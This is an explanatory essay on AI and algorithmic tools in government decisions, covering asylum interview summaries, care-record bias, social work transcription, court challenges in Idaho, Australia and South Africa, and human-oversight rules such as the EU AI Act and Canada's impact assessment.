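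Some older tools pick out passages from a file, as the summary sheet at the US Department of Veterans Affairs does. Many newer ones use a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. The model writes a new account of Petrie's medical history instead of copying the relevant lines. The result is easier to read, but rewriting can introduce kinds of mistakes that copying can't.

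### One missing sentence

Suppose the agency grants level three to anyone who needs help getting dressed on most days, and level two to people who need less. A hospital letter in Petrie's file records that she dressed herself after an examination. Eleven pages later, a nurse notes that Petrie's daughter has to dress her on four or five mornings a week. The language model's summary includes the hospital's observation but leaves out the nurse's. The official reads that Petrie can dress herself, sees that the screen suggests level two, and signs. If he had read the nurse's note, he would have given her level three.

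Every statement in that summary is true, and the official could trace each one to its source without finding the omission. To find it, he would have to read the rest of the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save him. He might suspect a gap if the summary didn't mention dressing, but it does. An official without automation bias could make the same mistake, because the contrary evidence isn't in front of him.

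A language model can also invent things, which people often call hallucination. If the summary stated wrongly that Petrie used a wheelchair, an official who had met her would notice. An official who had not met her could check the claim in a minute if the summary gave a page number, but without one he would have to search the whole file to be sure it didn't mention a wheelchair. He would probably miss a less noticeable invention, such as a wrong date for her injury.

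A change of emphasis is harder to identify. The nurse's sentence might become "manages dressing with some family support", which is arguably accurate but makes Petrie's need sound smaller. The official can't detect this without the original wording, and even with it he might think the paraphrase is fair.

### The Home Office pilots

In 2024, the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, tested two language model tools for asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff with and without each tool.

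| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each round | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The savings are rough estimates because staff logged their own cases and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative.

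Specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot. The Home Office's other findings about the tool therefore apply only to summaries that specialists had approved.

That includes its finding on the quality of decisions. Assessors reviewed a sample of finished decisions and upheld a similar proportion whether or not the caseworker had used a summary. This is mildly reassuring, but the Home Office did not give the sample size, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the assessors could have detected. The pilot was also too small to test fully whether outcomes changed for particular groups of claimants, though the results for the most common nationality did not differ significantly.

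None of the summaries showed where in the transcript a fact came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because of this, and only 42% of those surveyed thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. About 23%, or only six of the 26 respondents, were not fully confident in it. The search assistant did provide references, and users said the information and references were sufficient for 82% of queries.

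The Home Office also interviewed staff to check for over-reliance. None of those who had used the summaries felt that a summary had influenced their decision. Interviews are a poor way to detect this influence, because a caseworker who never learned a fact can't report that its absence made a difference.

### Failing a summary

According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers the search assistant from July 2025 and the summarising tool from April 2026. The group campaigns on digital rights and wants the department to suspend both tools. It identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI's current models are far more capable and might do better on the same transcripts, but that would need testing.

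Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), 22% failed a first assessment. The specialists reassessed 56 summaries and failed 30, about 15% of the 203. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%.

The comparison is not straightforward, because the specialists were applying a different test. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's rule, under which a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores two or below for factual consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A summary with huge gaps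 might still fail as not useful, but one like Petrie's, which is consistent with the file and helpful apart from one missing sentence, would probably pass. The 22% could therefore understate how often the tool leaves out something important.

Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. This objection conflates measuring the failure rate with protecting claimants. If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, they are enough to estimate the first-stage failure rate at roughly 17–28%, however many summaries the tool produced. But the checks did not protect claimants whose summaries nobody sampled. In the pilot, a specialist had reviewed every summary before a caseworker saw it.

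In a minister's reply from April 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department says caseworkers must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Illingworth points out that the advertised 23-minute saving comes from time spent reviewing the transcript, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That slightly overstates the problem, because a caseworker who already knows what a claim is about can read 50 pages faster, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But a caseworker who spends a third less time on the transcript is less likely to notice what the summary leaves out.

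Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. The specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries, so caseworkers evidently missed most of the bad ones or didn't report them. Claimants would be the best people to spot a missing fact, but Illingworth says they never see the summary.

There is even less information about the search assistant. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing had stopped. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the borders inspectorate had earlier found that one of the two tools varied in effectiveness and reliability. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

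### The same care record with the sex changed

The best evidence on emphasis comes from *Evaluating gender bias* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study that used the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman made a second version of each record with the person's gender swapped, then had language models summarise both versions. Since the two versions described the same needs, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

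Rickman tested two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, BART and T5. According to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*, the study produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, 48 for each person. Llama 3 used similar language for men and women, while Gemma's language differed by gender more than that of the 2019 models.

Gemma's summaries made women's needs sound less serious than men's. The LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in summaries about men. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* gives the example of an 84-year-old whose notes Gemma summarised once as a man's and once as a woman's. The summary for the man described a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while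 the one for the woman described her as "independent" despite some limitations.

A social worker who read only the woman's summary would have no reason to object to it, since many 84-year-olds are independent despite some limitations. Rickman could detect the pattern only by comparing thousands of twin records. A council could run the same test on a tool before buying it.

The study did not follow real decisions about care, so it can't show that women received less help. With nearly 30,000 pairs, even small differences in wording can be statistically significant. It was also unclear which models councils were using, and Google responded that Gemma had since reached its third generation. A later version may be free of the bias, but the comparison with the 2019 models is a good reason not to assume that it is. The Llama 3 result is encouraging because it means a language model can summarise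 care records without this fault.

### When the tool writes the record

Social workers in Britain increasingly use tools that record a conversation and turn it into notes. Suppliers usually call this transcription, but many of the tools also summarise, write reports or support decisions, according to Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust*. The tools are attractive because text-based work takes up so much of social workers' time, at least 68% according to an estimate cited in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026).

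The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with adult social care. Many of the social workers were enthusiastic and said the tools saved them time. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, but that the consequences could be serious if nobody reviews the output properly.

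CARE (2026), a Christian campaigning charity, reports the institute's finding that 85 local authorities use transcription tools in social care. It also says official records have contained false warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts. The interviews can't show how often such errors occur, and neither can the councils' own evaluations, because they concentrated on efficiency. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute called the current approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

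A caseworker who doubts the asylum tool's summary can go back to the transcript, but the note these tools produce for a social worker is often the only written record of the conversation. If the note leaves out what a woman said about her son taking her money, a manager who reads the whole file a month later won't know she said it, unless the council has kept the recording.

However, the social worker who first reviews the note is unusually well placed to do so, because they were in the room. If they check it that afternoon, and do more than glance at it, they can notice an omission from memory, which the asylum caseworker may not be able to do. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers accept full responsibility for the tools' output, but vary significantly in their views of its accuracy and of the human in the loop.

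### Drafting the decision

A draft decision combines a summary of the facts with a recommended outcome and the reasons for it. Unlike a summary alone, it gives the official an outcome to override, but it also supplies a ready-made argument for accepting that outcome.

A British asylum case may be an example, although nobody has proved that the Home Office used a language model in it. A Moroccan woman said she had fled a forced marriage and feared her husband would kill her. The refusal letter cited a Home Office note on Morocco dated July 2021. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the note supposedly showed that Morocco offered women like her enough protection. The first judge relied on the same note when rejecting her appeal.

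On 14 July 2026 a judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears further appeals, found that no such note seemed to have ever existed. Betty de G. (2026), in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*, reports that the judge thought the letter had features consistent with the use of AI, but stressed that its use was unproven. The department eventually produced a different internal note, which did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her situation.

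The Home Office's decision-maker and the first judge both missed the invented document, although this should be the easiest kind of error to catch, because anyone can look a document up without reading the claimant's file. Prosecutors in England also cited a Court of Appeal case that doesn't exist, in a record of their decision to continue a child's prosecution. An AI-generated search summary may have supplied the reference, according to EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026). The High Court still dismissed the challenge to the prosecution.

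The boilerplate refusal in Canada's *Safarian* case, apparently drawn from Chinook, was easy to recognise. But a language model can write reasons that mention the applicant's own job, course and family, so a refusal that an officer barely considered may look carefully considered.

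## Who answers for a mistake, and can the person affected challenge it?

The agency is usually legally responsible for a mistake, whether software or an official caused it. The person affected can often challenge the result but may not know that a tool was involved. A successful challenge may correct that person's case without changing the tool.

The official who signed off on Joan Petrie's claim never saw her physiotherapist's letter. Suppose the letter would have raised her care level from two to three. The supplier sold the agency software that couldn't read photographs. The agency accepted that limitation and chose the cut-offs between care levels. A manager expected each official to process forty claims a day, which left little time to look for missing evidence.

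Each of them has an excuse that could be true, even though Petrie has the wrong care level. The supplier can say it built what the contract specified, and the agency can say that officials were free to read the underlying records. The manager can say that staff were limited, and the official can say that nothing on the screen suggested a document was missing.

In public law, claimants usually don't have to work out who made a mistake, because they bring the challenge against the agency. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the use of software that set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. They sued the state health department, its director and its Medicaid administrator, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). They didn't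 have to prove which assessor, analyst or contractor had made the mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

Winning against an agency doesn't settle who inside it takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in a partly automated system, the human operator can take too much of the blame, even if they had little control over what the technology did. This can protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

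One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped cool the core. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

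The idea fits government offices fairly well, although Elish's cases are accidents with machinery and depend partly on how the press reported them. When an agency says that an official always makes the final decision, it also implies that the official is responsible for any wrong decision. This is especially awkward for Australia's aged care delegates, who formally decide funding levels but can't change them.

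Critics also make the opposite complaint, that officials use the tool to avoid responsibility. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the Idaho plaintiffs, asked each official he questioned under oath to explain how an assessment became a dollar figure. *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) reports that each official named a colleague who supposedly knew, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle". Eppink thought the officials had trusted the formula and assumed that someone else understood it, and he didn't accuse them of bad faith.

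Both complaints can be true of the same office. Senior managers can point to the official's signature when one case goes wrong, and to the formula when thousands of people complain. It seems fairer to assign blame according to what each party could have changed. Petrie's official could perhaps have asked whether she had sent anything else, but only the agency and its supplier could have made the software warn him that it had skipped a document.

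### Finding out about the tool

People can't complain about a tool unless they know the agency used one. Petrie's letter doesn't mention any software. In Canada, immigration applicants who blamed Chinook lost when they couldn't show how it had affected their files. The European right to an explanation of an automated decision, which the judges protected in *SCHUFA*, may not help someone whose case an official genuinely assessed.

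Some governments publish algorithm registers, which list the software they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, a rules-based system that caseworkers use when deciding whether someone qualifies for welfare. Avola probably falls outside the EU's definition of AI, but the city lists it anyway and labels it high-risk.

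The register describes the data Avola uses, the legal provisions it applies and how to complain, and stresses that the caseworker has the final say. From this, the public can see who is formally responsible and that Avola doesn't refuse people by itself. But as one participant in the study pointed out, the register can't convey the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, for instance, or have to justify any disagreement with Avola to quality assurance staff. Without knowing this, a reader can't tell whether caseworkers assess each claim or accept Avola's result without checking it.

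The register also records that the city has assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the entry for each assessment is just "Yes". The city let de Troya and colleagues read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights. However, in answer to the form's question about how the city measured errors, someone had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", which the city can't really know without counting them.

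A complaint about a decision goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The researchers could not establish whether anyone looks at the complaints together. If nobody does, ten people with the same problem might get ten separate replies while the fault stays in the software. A private contractor built Avola, and the participants from civil society groups could not tell from the register who that company answers to.

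The study had only eight participants: four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. Its examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, an outdated government record leads Avola to recommend a refusal, and the caseworker accepts it, believing that the software simply "implements the law". The researchers found no one this had happened to.

More detail might not help the people affected. An ombudsman employee said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen care more about what happened to the person than about how the system works. De Troya and colleagues still consider registers worthwhile. Compiling one can make a city review the software it uses, and journalists, ombudsmen and campaign groups may be able to use information that most claimants can't.

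### The legal grounds

Someone who does find out about a tool can usually rely on general public law, most of which is much older than the software. The details vary by country.

A duty to give reasons requires the agency to explain its decision well enough for the person to know what to dispute. "The software calculated level two" explains little. This ground is useful to people who know little about the tool, because they can challenge the reasons alone. The applicant in *Mehrara*, one of the Chinook cases, won because the officer hadn't dealt with her account of her career plans. Even after losing, though, an agency can often reach the same result again with better reasons.

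If the law gives an official a choice, the official must be willing to make it. Surrendering that choice to a fixed policy is called fettering discretion. In the leading English case, *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the policy as long as the ministry would listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, officials may follow a tool's recommendation in nearly every case, but a manager who forbids them to depart from it is probably acting unlawfully. A person can't use this argument where the law itself has removed the choice, as with home support levels in Australian aged care.

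Improper delegation occurs when the person whom the law names as decision-maker hands the decision to a person or system with no authority to make it. Taking a tool's advice isn't delegation. A claim of improper delegation is much stronger if the official signs but adds no judgment of their own, or if no official is involved, as when Australia's welfare system cancelled payments that the law required a person to consider. Legislatures can weaken this ground for challenge by passing laws that treat a computer's output as the official's decision.

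A person may also find that, legally, no decision was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later said he still owed interest. A computer had generated the letter from information an official entered into a template. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had never decided to waive the remaining interest. In their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their own mind, and the official had not done so about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must keep up with how agencies now work.

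Under the majority's reasoning, the taxpayer couldn't rely on a letter that most people would have taken as final. By the same reasoning, an agency might argue that an unfavourable automated letter isn't a decision either, which would leave the recipient with nothing for a court to review. The ruling also raises the question of whether an official who accepts a result with one click, as Petrie's official did with her care level, has reached a conclusion about it.

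Fair notice means telling people enough, early enough, for them to respond. It can apply to one person's case or to a change in the rules. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set weekly hours of home care, and some severely disabled people lost many hours of help. A state court invalidated this rule change in 2018 because the health department hadn't properly notified the public beforehand. The people affected won, but the ruling didn't establish how many hours anyone needed. A state can respond to such a ruling by proposing the same algorithm again with proper notice.

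Discrimination law prohibits treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It usually also covers neutral rules that disadvantage people with such a characteristic without sufficient justification. The Dutch data protection authority found the first kind of discrimination in the childcare benefits model, which used nationality directly. The second kind is harder to prove from a single refusal letter, because the claimant needs to know how the tool treats everyone else.

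### Idaho's care budgets

The Idaho dispute was first about fair notice, but it ended with a ruling against the formula itself. Each year, an assessor working for a state contractor visited the participant and completed a form of about six pages. The question about help with using the toilet had four options, from "independent" to "total support". The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted money according to the answers. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought it to $30,167.94 before further adjustments. A department employee then reviewed her plan for spending the money, but the plan had to fit the budget.

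Some budgets fell in 2011, by as much as 42% according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. A notice quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho told participants that the department had calculated their budgets from the form about their needs, but they did not know why the amounts had changed. The state called the formula a trade secret until the judge ordered its release, which Eppink says happened only a couple of weeks after the lawsuit began. The court also rejected two versions of the notice because neither properly explained the cuts. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group representing the plaintiffs, says the court later ruled against secrecy about another assessment tool, which 20 states were using.

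Once the plaintiffs had the formula, they could test it. The department had started with 3,512 records of past participants but could use only 733, because the rest had errors or missing information. One record gave a budget of $24 million. The department argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were substantial unknown errors too.

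The department's own staff estimated that the formula set budgets too low for up to 10% or 15% of participants. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. That is a reasonable argument against raising everyone's budget, but as the judge noted, hundreds of people could still have too little.

Staff could once look at these budgets again in a stage called reconsideration, after which 62% of budgets went up. This figure presumably covers only the budgets that staff reconsidered, many of which probably looked too low already. After the state abolished reconsideration, a programme manager could still raise a budget, but only to protect the participant's health and safety. A hearing officer considering an appeal against the spending plan couldn't change the budget.

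In March 2016 the court held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights*. This violated due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Idaho had to use better data and test the results regularly, whereas Arkansas could solve its problem by properly announcing the formula it already used.

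### South Africa's automated vetting

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant has far less human involvement than Idaho's programme. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. Applicants must have an income below R624 a month, which the social security agency, SASSA, checks against government databases and deposits in their bank accounts.

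The bank check counts money coming in, whatever it is for. Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to buy a school uniform for the sister's child. The deposit is more than R624, so the software treats her as having too much money. No official asks about the payment, though an official who did would soon learn that it wasn't income.

Under the regulations, people appointed by a minister to an independent tribunal decided appeals. But applicants could not submit evidence that they hadn't provided with the original application, and the online form accepted only the information it asked for. So the woman in the example could not have given the tribunal a letter from her sister. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the appeals process repeated the verification that had produced the refusal.

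Two civil society groups challenged the system. In January 2025, Judge Twala (2025) found in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the "fully automated" bank check breached the constitutional rights to equality and social security. He also struck down the database checks, the requirement to apply online and the ban on new evidence. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government didn't update them regularly. On equality, he reasoned mainly that the state treated these applicants worse than people applying for other grants, so the challenge didn't need statistics about race or sex.

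The ruling doesn't prohibit all automated checks. Judge Twala concluded that the government had kept using inaccurate checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. A government without that motive would have a better defence. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley similarly says in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are "not inherently unlawful" but need monitoring.

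It is hard to say how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The groups that brought the case cite a 33% error rate for the databases and say that 99% of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The appeals figure is poor evidence of how many refusals were wrong, because an appeal that repeats the same check without new evidence will nearly always fail, whether the refusal was right or not. An appeals process that works this way has a serious fault.

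Approved applications also fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. Gaffley attributes the drop to the digital process, but the same regulations lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, which probably explains part of the drop.

The government's strongest defence is the size of the programme. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that SASSA's lawyer told the Supreme Court of Appeal that about 15 million people were in the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. It may well be impractical for officials to check 15 million people every month, but that doesn't justify barring appellants from submitting new evidence. In the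 High Court, the government had conceded that the appeals process was too narrow. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that people with informal livelihoods particularly need human review because automated checks miss the context of their income.

The High Court's ruling may be overturned. Judge Twala himself allowed the government to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). SASSA was still running the monthly bank checks at the time of the hearing.

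### One wrong result or a pattern

An individual appeal can correct one person's result, but it is a poor way to find a fault in the tool. Suppose the software puts 600 people on too low a care level, 30 of them appeal, and officials correct all 30. The other 570 people still have the wrong level. If a different official handles each appeal, perhaps none of them will notice that the errors have the same cause.

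In a group claim, a court can consider the method the agency applies to everyone. In Idaho, 16 people represented all the roughly 3,600 participants in the programme, as well as new applicants. The ACLU of Idaho says the court's temporary order against the cuts restored about $30 million a year to a class of about 4,000 people, an average of about $7,500 each. An appeal by one participant would have restored nothing for most of them.

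Group claims are expensive and slow. Eppink estimated that testing the formula cost about $50,000, and the court awarded the plaintiffs more than $400,000 in legal fees for four years of work. Few people could risk that much over one care budget. The two sides settled in 2016. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps carry out a court's orders, to speed up work on a replacement formula, but by November 2025 Idaho had still not introduced a fair one, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

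Auditors can look for errors without waiting for anyone to complain. They can take a random sample of cases, including those of people who never appealed, and work out how often the tool is wrong and for whom. Michigan learned how unreliable the MiDAS fraud findings were when it reviewed them. Idaho's department could have done something similar before anyone sued. It knew it needed to recalibrate its formula every year but hadn't, and it had never checked how many participants received too little.

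An audit doesn't give anyone their money back, though, and the agency may ignore its findings. It also requires records of what the tool produced and what the official did with it. Appeals and audits are more useful together. Thirty successful appeals with the same cause are a good reason to audit the tool, and an audit can supply the figures on different groups that a discrimination claim needs.

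## What would make human review catch errors?

Human review would probably catch more errors if officials had independent evidence to compare with the tool's output, enough time to examine it, and nothing to lose by disagreeing. But there is little good evidence about which working arrangements help, so an agency that relies on review has to test whether its own officials notice mistakes. Review is meant to catch errors before a decision affects someone, whereas appeals and audits mostly find them afterward.

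### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green finds that, of the 41 policies he surveys, twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token signature. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and Green reads the research as showing that they usually can't. Policies on meaningful involvement depend on officials understanding the tool and weighing its advice against everything else in the file, but people tend to over-rely on tools even after training.

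Catching errors is hard partly because of what reviewers are asked to do. An agency often adopts a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when the tool is wrong. Green argues that this judgment is harder than making the prediction.

Green also argues that oversight policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing.

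Like Elish, Green warns that blame can shift to the operators. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the operators, and the police chief later blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had himself estimated the system's error rate at 96%. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who ran it.

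From this he concludes that an agency should improve a tool or stop using it if the agency distrusts the tool enough to count on frequent overrides, or if the tool leaves out something the decision requires.

France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), agrees that human intervention doesn't always improve an automated system's results and can make them worse. But Green's conclusion seems too strong for tools that leave out facts no designer could list in advance. The Colorado social workers had such facts and still benefited from the score. Green's claim about legitimacy is plausible but rests on examples. Nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a bad tool if they couldn't promise human review.

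### Evidence and approval before use

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would make an agency justify a high-stakes tool before using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, which depends on rigorous testing and openness about its code and data.

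Setting Joan Petrie's weekly amount takes little discretion, so Green would let software do most or all of the work if the calculator is reliable. Setting her care level takes much more discretion, so Green would have officials decide alone unless a tool was trustworthy and research showed that it improved their decisions.

The agency would also need evidence that its proposed form of review works. Green suggests testing the tool first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who would use it. The agency would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and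 must respond to public comments.

One objection is cost. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 trying to build a fair welfare model, and a small council could hardly afford that for every tool. Green would apply the full process only to tools above some threshold of importance. Agencies could also share results, though he warns that officials' responses depend on local details. The Amsterdam pilot did at least give the city good reason to drop the model.

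Delaying a tool to test it can also harm people. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and unaided officials get 12% wrong. If the tool would cut that to 10%, a year of testing means 2,000 errors that the tool would have prevented. If it would raise the rate to 14%, skipping the test means 2,000 extra errors a year until somebody notices. When both outcomes are equally likely, the test is worthwhile if the bad tool would otherwise have stayed in use for more than a year, and Robodebt lasted more than three years.

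A harder objection is that Green's process requires evidence for the tool but not for the officials it might replace. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were biased too. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can pursue other reforms instead of keeping the status quo. That is true, but his process doesn't require it to. A fairer rule would have the agency measure unaided officials in the same test and publish both results. The agency could also shorten the delay by moving from laboratory tests to a small randomised trial on real cases.

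Public approval is the weakest part of the proposal. A council debate can settle whether people accept a use of software, but most councillors can't judge whether an experiment was sound. Voters may also be content with a tool that is harsh on benefit claimants.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty starts in December 2027 for high-risk benefits tools, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

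The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system. A high-risk tool that left officials as little choice as Australia's aged care algorithm would probably not meet that requirement. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

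An inspector can easily check that a system has a stop button, but checking whether officials are aware of automation bias is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily address such requirements. Proving that automation bias affected a particular decision is also difficult, because often nobody can say what an unbiased official would have decided. Even an official who is well aware of the bias can approve forty claims a day without checking them. Because the article uses the word "effectively", regulators can ask for evidence that overseers catch errors, but the article doesn't prescribe a test.

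### Canada's four impact levels

Canada bases its requirements for automated decision systems on a score. Before launching one, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, describes a version with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level.

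The table combines these score bands with the number of outside experts required by the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The last three columns come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Experts who review the system before launch | Final decision | Training | Approval |
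|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | May be automated | None required | None required |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | May be automated | Written documentation | None required |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | Documentation and courses | Head of department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board |

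The deduction can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. Suppose a benefits tool gets 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the department's privacy, consultation and data quality measures are good enough to earn the deduction, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%. That puts the tool at level II, where the 2023 directive doesn't require a person to make the final decision. Those measures may well make the tool safer, but they don't show that a person isn't needed to make the final decision.

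The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer. This is suitably cautious for questions about reducing risk, because the department gets less credit, but it makes the tool look safer when the department can't answer a question about risk.

The expert reviewers check the questionnaire and consider data, fairness, privacy and security, among other things. The guide suggests giving them information on staff training and where people intervene, but it includes no specific instruction to check whether officials notice the system's mistakes.

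A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), went somewhat further and proposed requiring people to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness at levels III and IV. Departments would also have to document complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use them to correct problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date for the revised directive.

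### Changing how officials work

An agency can improve review without a new law by having the official record a provisional decision before the software shows its suggestion. Petrie's official would read the file, enter a care level, and only then see that the tool suggests two. If he had entered three, the difference would give him a reason to look again. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved how people worked with algorithms.

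The drawback is that the official has to work through every file, which takes time the agency may have bought the tool to save. He might also stick with a wrong first answer. If he has read only the software's summary, his provisional view isn't independent of the software. An agency could reduce the extra work by using this step only for refusals, or for a random share of cases.

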